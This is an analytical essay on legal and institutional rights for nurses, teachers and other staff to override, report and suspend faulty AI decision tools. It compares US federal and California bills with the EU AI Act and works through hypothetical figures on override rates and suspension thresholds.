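One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut, so they reduced the flow of emergency water. The panel's design made this mistake easy to make, but early accounts focused on the operators. Elish's cases show that accounts of an accident can focus on operators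 even when the design contributed to their mistake, but not how often this happens.

The records that hospital software keeps could make such blame more likely. At the thresholds in the Michigan sepsis study, a nurse would receive about 163 false alerts for every 25 correct ones. If she dismisses one of the 25 and the patient dies, the chart will show when the alert appeared and when she dismissed it. Nobody is likely to examine the earlier false alerts that made her mistake understandable.

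By itself, a right to override could make this problem worse. Once a nurse has the formal power to reject any output, a hospital or software company can argue that she should have used it. AB 2575 addressed this with a clause on *superseding cause*, a later event that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability. Suppose a faulty tool recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse gives it, harming the patient. If a court treated her failure to override the tool as a superseding cause, the developer would not be liable.

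According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred them from arguing that a worker's failure to override the system ended the defendants' responsibility. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), still let a developer present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. In the example, the developer could have argued that the nurse was 40% to blame, but not that her mistake cleared it of responsibility.

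### What each law would protect

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2997, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred the bill to its health and labour committee, and it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027. It offers the broadest protection of the texts compared here.

It would cover anyone who needs a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. It would also cover people who make coverage decisions for insurers, which could include staff like those at naviHealth. A professional could override an output if the law required her to, or if she judged that doing so was appropriate for the patient and it was within her *scope of practice* (the tasks her licence allows). Her employer could not fire her, give her a worse schedule or mark her down in a performance review for overriding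 it.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the health department's civil rights office would check that employers had a policy allowing overrides and had trained staff to use it. The Labor Department would handle retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue, and an employer could not force them into private arbitration. State attorneys general could enforce any part of the bill. But the bill would not protect a professional from a malpractice claim over the override itself.

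California's legislature passed AB 2575 on 31 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The bill covered workers who provide direct patient care, so it would probably have excluded an insurer's case manager. It would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on her override of, or reliance on, an AI tool's output, if she had used professional judgment within her scope of practice. She would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow the hospital's written policies, except any policy that required staff to accept the output.

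Protecting reliance as well as overrides was sensible because it dealt with both sides of the double bind. The word "solely" was a weakness, because a hospital that fired a nurse after one override and two late arrivals could say that the override was not the only reason. The federal bill borrows a burden of proof from aviation whistleblower law, under which the nurse would have to show that the override contributed to her dismissal. The hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If it had kept other nurses who were late twice, it would probably lose.

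The two bills also differ in which tools they cover. The federal definition includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines. AB 2575 covered only AI systems, which it defined as systems that can infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, so a hospital could have argued that the law did not cover a simple rule-based sepsis alert.

Newsom signed **AB 1979** the same day. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent judgment when decision-support tools inform care, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). AI may not independently perform tasks that the law reserves for licence holders. The hospital has a duty under the law, but a nurse who disagrees with the software gets no specific protection. If a hospital ignored the duty, she would presumably have to complain to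 the Department of Public Health, which licenses California's hospitals and clinics.

The European Union's AI Act regulates both AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that grade pupils or sort emergency patients, so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

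The power to override therefore belongs to whoever the hospital or school chooses as overseer. A nurse or teacher without that role gains nothing directly, and the Act does not specifically protect even an overseer from being disciplined for an override. It does extend EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Each country decides how far it can fine public bodies such as state schools.

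These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, including grading, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

| Text | Who may override | Standard | Protection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2997 (not passed) | Health professionals, including insurers' coverage reviewers | Own judgment, within scope of practice | Broad job protection; none against malpractice claims | Health and Labor departments, states, private lawsuits |
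| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Workers providing direct patient care | Professional judgment, subject to the standard of care | No retaliation based "solely" on an override or reliance | Labor Commissioner |
| AB 1979 (signed) | Licensed clinicians, through a duty on facilities | Independent professional judgment | None specific to overrides | Presumably the Department of Public Health |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers chosen by the organisation | Overseer's decision in the particular situation | For reporting breaches, not for overriding | National authorities |

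### A nurse who refuses to give fluids

Suppose a nurse in Hart's position declines to give a patient two litres of fluid because she has seen the patient's dialysis catheter. A physician then orders a different treatment, and the hospital gives the nurse a written warning for breaking its sepsis protocol.

Under S. 2997 she would have a strong complaint, because she made a judgment about the patient and a warning counts as an adverse action. But the hospital could argue that the software only flagged sepsis, that she never disagreed with the flag, and that she had instead disobeyed the charge nurse. The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the tool's output, so her complaint would depend on whether the recommendation for fluids came from the software or from the protocol attached to it. AB 2575 would have had the same problem, although its clause on policies requiring staff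 to accept an output would have helped her.

Neither bill would have let her order the drug the physician chose, because ordering it is outside a nurse's scope of practice. For a nurse, the right to override is mainly a right to refuse, and someone nearby has to authorise any alternative. If a hospital has no physician available overnight, a nurse can exercise the right and the patient may still go untreated.

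A better law would define overriding an AI output to include refusing a treatment that a protocol calls for in response to that output. It would also require the practitioner to immediately tell someone who can order an alternative.

### Newsom's objection

AB 2575 was one of nine AI bills that California's unions asked Newsom to sign. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven and vetoed two, both of which would have protected health workers. In 2022 he also vetoed *Assembly Bill No. 858* (California Legislature, 2022), which dealt with health technology and workers' rights.

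According to Bihorac's summary of the veto message, Newsom objected that the bill would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. The Commissioner mostly handles matters like unpaid wages and retaliation. Newsom did not discuss the clause on superseding cause, so his reasons for rejecting it are unknown.

The bill's drafters had anticipated this objection. Under the final text, the Commissioner had to decide only why the employer had acted, and did not have to make a final determination of whether the worker had met the standard of care. A ruling on retaliation would not decide a malpractice or licensing case.

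That answer works when the employer's reason is plainly about something else, such as theft or lateness, but less well when the override is itself the alleged mistake. Suppose a nurse dismisses an alert, the patient turns out to have sepsis, and the hospital fires her. She says the hospital fired her for the override, and the hospital says it was for leaving the sepsis untreated. It is hard to tell whether the hospital's reason is genuine without some idea of whether her care was acceptable. Newsom was right that this problem existed, but it was a poor reason to reject the whole bill, since there are several ways to deal with it.

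The Commissioner could look at how the hospital treats similar mistakes. If it gave extra training to five nurses who missed sepsis when there was no alert, but fired the one who missed it after dismissing an alert, the override was probably the reason for the firing. The Commissioner doesn't need clinical expertise to make this comparison, but a small clinic may have no similar cases to compare.

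A licensing board could decide the clinical question instead. Boards have the expertise, and the June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) already gave the medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who broke its disclosure rules. But a board can also take away a nurse's licence, so a nurse who has just received a warning may not want to send it the details of her decision.

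Clinical peers from outside the hospital seem a better choice. Two or three experienced nurses could answer one written question: could a competent nurse have made this decision, given what she knew at the time? The Commissioner would consider their answer before deciding the employer's motive. The peers would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, because a nurse without a salary cannot wait a year. AB 2575 would also have helped by letting the Commissioner order temporary relief during an investigation.

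The federal bill mostly avoids the question of whether an override was right by relying on the professional's own judgment. A worker has to prove only that she thought the override was appropriate for the patient and that she acted within her scope of practice. This makes enforcement easier, but it also gives considerable protection to a careless nurse who acts sincerely. AB 2575 required more of the worker, which made it harder to enforce.

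Hospitals raised a different objection. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that his organisation read the bill as protecting clinicians from remedial action when their overrides harmed patients. The association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* repeats this reading in describing the vetoed bill. This overstates the protection in the final text, because workers still had to meet the standard of care and employers could give evidence that they had not. Harm alone would not have justified discipline, but a reasonable override can still end badly, as some did in the study of prescribing alerts in intensive care, and punishing staff for bad luck would also discourage good decisions.

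Cost was a weaker argument against the version that reached Newsom. In the spring, the University of California estimated that compliance would cost about $30 million a year, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). Most of that was for collecting information from software vendors about every tool, which legislators removed from the bill's requirements before the final vote. The low estimate for the Labor Commissioner's work was just over $300,000 a year. The high estimate, $3 million to $7 million, also came before the last amendments.

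### Would protection change what staff do?

Even a well-enforced right to override might not remove what deters professionals from using it. The Polish job-centre counsellors could all change the profile a computer gave a jobseeker, but they did so in 0.58% of cases. Habit, trust in the computer and lack of time could each have kept the number low, and a ban on retaliation affects none of them.

Employers can also discourage overrides without punishing anyone for a specific override. A manager might praise the ward with the highest compliance rate, or put the override button behind four extra screens. The federal bill is meant to limit some of this pressure by restricting how employers share data on an individual professional's overrides. But the bail study found large and persistent differences between judges, and a hospital that cannot discuss individual records may struggle to help staff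 who override badly. A better rule would let a clinical supervisor use the data for training but forbid its use in pay or discipline.

Malpractice is an even harder problem. Neither S. 2997 nor AB 2575 would have protected a clinician from a patient's claim that an override was negligent. That was the right choice, because a patient harmed by a careless decision should have a remedy whether or not software was involved. But the pressure found in the mock-juror experiment would remain. A right to override may do little to reduce a nurse's fear of a lawsuit, even though it can make her less afraid of her manager.

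The right would probably help most at a company like naviHealth, where an explicit target deterred staff from overriding. Managers could not enforce a 1% limit through reviews and dismissals if each adverse review gave the employee grounds for a complaint. Where staff defer because they are rushed or unsure, better staffing and feedback would probably help more.

### When extra overrides are worth having

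The last premise depends on the quality of the overrides that would happen only because of the new protection. Nobody has measured whether these would be better or worse than the ones staff already make. They could be worse if staff already override the obvious errors and only doubtful cases are left, or better if staff now hold back in serious cases because they expect the most scrutiny there.

The break-even rule for single overrides still gives a standard. Let *s* be the share of the extra overrides that set aside a wrong output. As before, *B* is the benefit of acting on a right output and *C* is the cost of acting on a wrong one. The extra overrides do more good than harm when

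*s* × *C* > (1 − *s*) × *B*.

If a correct sepsis alert does as much good as 20 unnecessary work-ups do harm, more than 95% of the extra overrides have to be right for them to be beneficial overall. That is a high standard when the alert only prompts a quick look at the patient. If the output instead leads to a treatment that would hurt the wrong patient as much as it would help the right one, just over half of the overrides have to be right.

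The law could therefore distinguish between checking and treating. It could let a hospital require a nurse to check the patient after every alert, but protect her if she then decides not to give the fluids. None of the four texts makes this distinction, although AB 2575's requirement to meet the standard of care might have had much the same effect.

### Free override, a reason or a second opinion

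With *free override*, a practitioner sets the output aside and carries on. This is quick and suits emergencies, but it leaves little information about what happened.

An employer can instead require a reason. Giving one takes a few seconds if the form is short, and it may make people stop and think. It also gives the practitioner some protection, since a note such as "dialysis catheter, risk of fluid overload" is much easier to defend later than an unexplained refusal. But staff who have to explain many overrides will start clicking the first option on the list. Nobody could tell from the sepsis forms at the Michigan children's hospital whether nurses were doing this. In an emergency, the nurse should be able to act first and give the reason afterwards.

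A *second opinion* stops more bad overrides but also some good ones, and it may discourage staff from asking to override at all. In this invented example, staff want to override 100 outputs, 60 of which are wrong. A reviewer approves 90% of the good overrides and 30% of the bad ones. In the third row, the extra step also discourages a third of staff from asking, whether or not they are right.

| Design | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Net value if both matter equally | Net value if a good one matters four times as much |
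|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | 60 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Second opinion | 54 | 12 | 42 | 204 |
| Second opinion that deters a third | 36 | 8 | 28 | 136 |

If good and bad overrides matter equally, a second opinion is better than none, even when it deters many people from overriding. If a good override matters four times as much as a bad one, a second opinion is at best slightly better, and much worse if it deters people. The reviewer's independence also matters, because a manager with a compliance target will approve fewer good overrides, and a reviewer who sees the tool's output first may just agree with it.

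An employer can also require approval for overrides in only one direction. Allegheny's original rule required it for screening out high-scoring families but not for investigating low-scoring ones. This makes sense if missing a child in danger is the worse error. But needless investigations also hurt families, and the rule makes investigating the easier choice.

### A teacher who disagrees with a grade

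None of the American bills compared here covers teachers. S. 2997 would protect school nurses, but teachers have to rely on their contracts or their district's rules. The EU classes AI systems that grade pupils' work as high-risk, so from December 2027 a school that uses one will have to give someone the authority to overrule it.

Suppose such a system grades 1,000 final essays and marks 20 of them far too low. Teachers object to 15 of those scores and to 60 reasonable ones. If teachers can override scores freely, 15 pupils get the mark they deserve and 60 get one that is too generous. The generous marks are unfair to pupils whose teachers were less protective, and a teacher who knows the pupil may find it hard to be strict.

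The school could instead send the 75 essays to a second teacher who does not know the pupils or either score. If that teacher supports 14 of the 15 justified objections and 12 of the other 60, undeserved increases fall from 60 to 12. At five minutes an essay, the extra marking takes a little over six hours. Requiring a second opinion is a much better rule here than in an emergency department, because a pupil can wait a few days for a grade but a patient with low blood pressure cannot wait that long for treatment.

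Under either design, the five bad scores that nobody challenged remain. The teachers' corrections also don't change the software, so it may misgrade the same kind of essay the next year.

### Can human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argues that rules like these can do harm. He found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because they defer to bad outputs and override good ones. The promise of human oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt tools they should have rejected, and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame when things go wrong.

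An experiment described by the California State Assembly supports the point about ability. Clinicians diagnosing the causes of patients' breathing problems from X-rays were right 73% of the time without help. A good AI model raised their accuracy to between 76% and 78%, but a deliberately biased one lowered it to 62%. They were free to reject all of the biased model's suggestions, and would have been more accurate if they had. Explaining how the model reached its answers did not solve the problem.

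California's experience also gives some support to Green's point about legitimacy. Early versions of AB 2575 would have made hospitals disclose how their tools worked and banned technology that replaced or limited professional judgment. Opponents said the ban could affect useful cancer-screening software, and legislators dropped it in April. By the end of August they had removed the disclosure duties as well. The remaining bill mainly covered how workers respond to a tool and who is liable afterwards. Newsom vetoed it and signed AB 1979, which leaves judgment with the clinician but adds no specific protection for clinicians who go against the software. A hospital can now point to the clinician as the person in charge, which is close to what Elish warned about.

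Green would instead require the agency to justify the tool before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could review both. A hospital could do something similar by testing whether its own nurses catch planted errors before it relies on them to catch real ones.

The best reply is that a nurse needs a right to override because the tool is already on her ward and she may see that it is wrong about her patient. Green is criticising policies that permit a tool *because* a person will check it, but a right to override doesn't have to serve as a safety case for the tool. Refusing the nurse that protection would not make the hospital test the tool any better. AB 2575's clause on superseding cause also addressed part of Green's worry about blame, because a developer could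 not have escaped liability by pointing to the nurse.

This reply succeeds only if the law keeps the two things separate. Regulators should not give a tool credit for having an override button unless someone has shown that staff use it well. They should also judge the tool by what happens to patients when real staff use it, including the errors those staff miss.

Even when staff override a tool well, many of its errors remain. Suppose a tool is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 patients, and staff with full legal protection correct 60 of those errors. Then 40 of every 1,000 patients still get the wrong output. Staff also have to keep catching errors from the same fault, and a tired or new nurse may catch fewer.

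The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a pneumonia model that, when researchers tested it, recommended sending asthma patients home. In the past, such patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them so intensively, but the model had learned only that they survived. An experienced doctor would probably reject that advice at once, but some other faults are almost impossible to correct this way.

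The other fault was in a tool from the health company Optum that helped decide which patients got extra care. It predicted patients' healthcare costs rather than how ill they were. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the tool gave Black patients lower risk scores. A nurse looking at one of those patients would have seen a believable score. She might have raised the score of someone who seemed especially unwell, but the others would still have been at a disadvantage, and only changing what the tool predicted could fix that.

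## A right to escalate and to stop a system

Nobody could have corrected Optum's tool one patient at a time, because it was designed to predict the wrong thing. Fixing that kind of fault takes someone who can investigate the tool, and sometimes someone who can switch it off in the meantime. Staff in most workplaces can already complain, but a right to escalate would oblige the institution to act on the complaint. That obligation can take four forms.

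### Four rights and who could hold them

A *right to report* lets a practitioner record a suspected fault and requires her employer to accept the record without punishing her for it. A *right to an answer* requires a named person to tell her, by a deadline, what they found and decided. A *right to trigger review* lets her require the institution to investigate. A *right to suspend* lets her order a system stop, which takes the tool away from everyone until someone has reviewed it.

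People can have some of these rights without the others. Colleen Taylor could report Robodebt's central flaw and met with senior officials, but she could not force an investigation.

Every worker can safely hold the first two rights, since handling a report takes the institution little more than the time to read it and reply. Giving every worker the power to suspend a system is riskier, because the chance of a mistaken suspension grows with the number of staff. If a hospital has 200 nurses, and each has a 1% chance in any week of wrongly concluding that a sound tool should be turned off, then letting any one of them suspend it creates an 87% chance of a mistaken suspension that week. Requiring five objections lowers that chance to about 5%. If a real fault raises each nurse's chance of objecting to 5%, five or more will object in about 97% of weeks.

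A 5% weekly chance means two or three mistaken objections a year. That is tolerable if five objections trigger a review, but not if they switch off a tool that saves lives. The calculation also assumes that nurses decide independently. Five objections from one ward on one bad night are weaker evidence than five from different wards, so the rule should require objections from more than one team.

| Right | Who could hold it | Risk if too few people hold it | Risk if too many do |
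|---|---|---|---|
| To report | Every worker | Faults stay hidden on one ward | Duplicate reports |
| To an answer | Everyone who reports | Staff stop reporting | Reviewers spend their time on replies |
| To trigger review | A set number of workers, or any committee member | Managers ignore a pattern | Reviewers cannot keep up |
| To suspend | A committee or on-call reviewer; one worker for the most dangerous tools; a regulator across institutions | A dangerous tool stays on overnight | A useful tool keeps going off |

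A regulator is most useful when the institution itself is committed to a faulty system, as the Australian government was with Robodebt, or when many institutions use the same faulty tool. But a regulator can suspend only systems under its authority. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

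### Clinicians flag and a committee investigates

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that described Michigan's pause, Finlayson and colleagues proposed dividing the work between clinicians and a governance committee. Clinicians watch for outputs that conflict with their judgment and for changes in their patients or practice. They flag these to the committee, which includes people who understand the model and people who understand how staff use it. The committee monitors the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy, investigates what clinicians flag, and decides whether to retrain the model or temporarily turn it off. It then tells the clinician that it has noted the concern and what, if anything, it has done.

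The division makes sense because clinicians and committees notice different changes. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, describe a melanoma classifier whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had marked the skin with a surgical pen. A dermatologist knows that her clinic marks the skin, but a committee looking at a database might not. They also describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data software. Doctors might have noticed odd predictions, but the technology department knew the date of the change.

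Some shifts are too diffuse for any clinician to notice. When US insurers switched to new diagnostic codes, the recorded frequency of about one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%.

Under this proposal, clinicians would have a way to report problems and would get an answer, but the committee would decide what to review and suspend. Finlayson and colleagues set no deadline for the answer and provide no way to bypass a committee that gets it wrong. A committee that approved a tool may also be reluctant to find fault with it. As a partial remedy, Joyce and colleagues suggest keeping the team that deploys a tool separate from the team that oversees it.

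*AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* attributes nurses' under-reporting of safety incidents to workload, limited feedback and a culture of blame. The duty to answer gives the nurse feedback, and it also gives her a chance to object if the committee has misunderstood her.

### What American hospitals have now

The most prominent American guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, gives staff less than Finlayson and colleagues proposed. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and companies, published it in September 2025. They ask hospitals to set up a governance structure, monitor their tools, train staff, and report errors to leaders and vendors. They also want hospitals to record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident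 systems and share them, without identifying details, through an independent body.

All of this is voluntary, partly because the two organisations worry that mandatory reporting would stifle innovation. Their guidance sets no deadline for replying to staff and doesn't specify who may switch off a tool. A hospital could follow it closely and still give nurses no right beyond submitting a form.

CHAI went further in May 2026, when it announced a set of governance playbooks (CHAI, 2026). Its slides for community clinics, *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), advise organisations to define escalation and override paths, open a channel for concerns and set criteria for retiring a tool. The resources include a template for telling staff what happened to their reports. A week after the playbooks came out, the Joint Commission launched a certification programme. It is also voluntary, and it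 assesses how hospitals govern AI but does not certify any tool, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large health system that has a reporting channel but hasn't adapted it to AI. The VA gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information. Staff had shared 135 prompts for these tools in an internal app, and the department's inspector general classed 79 as clinical, mostly for drafting medical notes. The inspector general's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the tools' risks.

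The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), came out in June. Inspectors searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that the tools did no harm. The reporting system had no category for AI, and the VA could not tell which notes AI had helped to write. If a chat tool left a drug allergy out of a summary and the patient had a reaction, staff would probably have reported it as a medication error. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented information. If uncorrected, 44% of these inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment, or about seven per 1,000 sentences. The VA's rate could be higher or lower, depending on the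 tool and the prompt.

Staff were discussing one of the tools on an internal site that had almost 11,000 active users and about 1,300 posts and replies in 90 days. But the patient safety centre's AI lead reported having only one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health. The centre had asked in 2025 for an AI option in the reporting system's list of causes, but had received no formal decision. After the January warning, VA leaders began working with the centre, which planned to add the category. The department aims to finish its response to all three of the inspector general's recommendations by April 2027.

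Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, already has an AI flag in its safety reports. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works on AI governance there, describe how it works. When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the people accountable for the AI tool involved. A separate log takes complaints that aren't safety events, such as a tool that fits badly into the working day. The design is sensible, but Joyce and colleagues don't report how many faults it has found or how quickly Duke fixed them. The flag also depends on the reporter or a reviewer suspecting that AI was involved.

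### Aviation's confidential reports

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) describes these events as the background to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976.

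Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA acts as a third party, so reporters don't have to confess to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which can punish them. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, look for hazards, and send alerts to organisations with the authority to act.

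Pilots who break a rule and report the incident in time also get some protection. The regulator can still find that they broke the rule, but it waives the penalty. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, from a law firm, explains that the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a pilot who lost the protection because his conduct, although not deliberate, did not count as inadvertent either.

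According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. More than 10,000 reports now arrive each month. NASA also says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. These figures are good evidence that aviation workers trust the channel, but they don't show how many crashes it has prevented, because better aircraft, training and navigation also made flying safer over the same decades.

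The comparison with AI is imperfect for three reasons. Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but a doctor reading a fluent AI summary may never learn what it left out. A warning about the approach to one airport is useful to every airline that flies there, whereas a warning about a sepsis model at one hospital may not apply at another that uses a different version or threshold, or treats different patients. NASA can also send its alerts to a regulator with power over the whole aviation system, while American hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to keep a tool.

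### Toyota's cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a defect or falls behind can pull a cord. A light shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving while they work on the problem, but that part of the line stops if they haven't solved it by the time the car reaches a fixed point.

The best-known evidence comes from a factory in Fremont, California, that General Motors had closed after years of poor quality and absenteeism. GM and Toyota reopened it together in 1984, rehired many of its workers and gave them the cord. Within a few years, the cars were about as good as those from Toyota's Japanese plants. But the partners had also changed training, teamwork and the relationship with the union, so the turnaround doesn't show how much the cord contributed.

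Pulling the cord first brings help, and the line stops only if the help fails, which is a useful model for AI. A hospital could copy it by having a nurse's urgent report about an AI tool page an on-call reviewer, who must respond within, say, 30 minutes. The tool would shut off if the reviewer failed to respond or could not rule out a dangerous fault.

Factories have two advantages over hospitals, though. A missing bolt is easier to notice than a risk score that is a few points too low, which looks like any other score. Waiting also doesn't harm an unfinished car, but a patient can deteriorate while a warning tool is off.

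### Assignment despite objection

American nurses' unions have a form for unsafe assignments, often called an *assignment despite objection*. A nurse who thinks she has too many patients, or patients she isn't trained to care for, first tells her supervisor. If nothing changes, she records her objection on the form and usually does the work anyway. The union keeps a copy of the form. Some contracts also set up a committee of nurses that reviews the forms for patterns and reports what it finds to management, and a few let an outside panel settle disputes.

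The forms create a dated record, which Melissa Beebe's complaints about the sepsis alerts at UC Davis seem to lack. Evidence that the forms make patients safer is thin, and most of it comes from unions. The number of forms also depends on how willing nurses are to file them, so a ward with few forms may be well staffed, or its nurses may have given up on filing them.

A complaint about an AI tool would need more detail than one about staffing. Managers and nurses can check a staffing complaint by counting the people on the shift, but to check an AI complaint they need the tool's version, the output, the time and the fact that made the nurse doubt the output. Nurses can also object only to outputs they see, so if a tool fails to flag a patient, they may have nothing on the screen to object to.

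### Override rates as a warning signal

Institutions can track how often staff override a tool's outputs, without waiting for anyone to file a report. If the rate suddenly rises, something has probably changed. A simple rule is to start a review when the weekly override rate goes more than three standard errors above its usual level.

Take a tool that produces 200 outputs a week, of which staff normally override 30%, or 60. The standard error is

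√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0324, or 3.24 percentage points.

Three standard errors are about 9.7 points, so the limit is about 39.7%. That is 79.4 of 200, so it takes 80 overrides to trigger a review. If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce 80 or more in about one week in 600, so a hospital that monitors 50 tools this way should expect about four false alarms a year.

The rule detects large changes well but often misses moderate ones. If staff override 80% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones, a 30% override rate means that about one output in 11 is wrong. If a software update then doubles the number of errors, the override rate rises only to 35%. The chance of reaching 80 overrides in any week is then about 8%, so the hospital would wait about three months on average for the alarm.

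Adding up four weeks of outputs, 800 in total, lowers the limit to about 34.9%. The same doubling of errors then has a slightly better than even chance of crossing it in the first four weeks after the update. A hospital could sensibly run both checks, the weekly one to catch sudden failures and the four-week one to catch slower decline.

Neither check detects steady errors. If a tool has been wrong about the same patients since its first day, those errors are already part of the 30%. Optum's tool might never have triggered an alarm, because its scores for Black patients were too low from the start. The rule also fails if nurses accept every output, because the override rate is then zero whether the tool is wrong about 5% of patients or 50%. Finding these errors requires checking a random sample of outputs, including ones that staff accepted.

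An average can hide a local failure too. If one ward receives 20 of the 200 outputs and its override rate jumps from 30% to 90%, total overrides rise from 60 to 72, too small a rise to trigger a response. Hospitals should therefore look at wards and patient groups separately, although smaller numbers make the limits wider.

Short staffing can trigger the rule even when the tool is working normally. If half of the week's outputs arrive on understaffed shifts and rushed nurses dismiss 50% of them, those 50 dismissals plus the usual 30 from the other shifts total exactly 80. An influx of unusual patients, a rumour about the tool or a labour dispute could have the same effect. Repeated alerts about one patient also make false alarms more common, because a nurse who dismisses the first will probably dismiss the rest, but the formula treats them as separate decisions.

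For these reasons, crossing the limit should start a review but not switch the tool off. The reviewer can compare the override rate with staffing, patient numbers and recent software changes, then read a sample of charts. The rule also requires a baseline, which many institutions don't have. None of the 11 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

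### When to switch a tool off

Whether to suspend a tool during a review depends on how likely it is to be faulty and on the harm of each possible mistake. Let *f* be the chance that the tool is seriously faulty, given the evidence so far. Let *H* be the harm per week of leaving a faulty tool on, and *G* the benefit lost per week by turning a sound one off. Suspension is better when

*f* × *H* > (1 − *f*) × *G*,

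or, rearranged, when *f* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *H*).

A hospital might use a tool that recommends drug doses. If a faulty version would do 20 units of harm a week, and turning off a sound one would do one unit, mostly by taking up pharmacists' time, the hospital should suspend the tool once the chance of a fault exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. One credible report of a tenfold overdose might be enough.

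A hypothetical warning tool saves ten lives a week when it works. When it fails, it mostly becomes useless, and the wasted effort causes one death a week. The hospital should leave it on unless the chance of a fault exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor is closer to this case, so a burst of complaints about false alarms would justify an urgent review but not an immediate stop.

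| Tool | Harm of leaving a faulty tool on | Harm of turning a sound tool off | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose recommendation | Overdoses within hours | Pharmacists work out doses by hand | One nurse or pharmacist can suspend it |
| Warning tool with proven benefit | Wasted checks and missed patients | Preventable deaths | A committee suspends it only on strong evidence |
| Essay scoring | Wrong grades, correctable before results are final | Later results | Hold the results while teachers rescore a sample |
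| Welfare debt calculation | People pay money they don't owe | The government collects debts later | A few documented errors stop new demands |

Nobody will know *f*, *G* or *H* exactly in an emergency. But a hospital can decide which row a tool resembles before deploying it, when it will probably judge better than it would under pressure.

A hospital often does not need to stop a tool completely. It could turn the tool off on one ward, for one group of patients or for one type of output. It could also run the tool silently, so that only the reviewers see its scores. This protects patients from bad outputs and gives reviewers fresh cases to check, so it is usually better for the investigation than switching the tool off completely. However, patients lose the benefit of any correct warnings.

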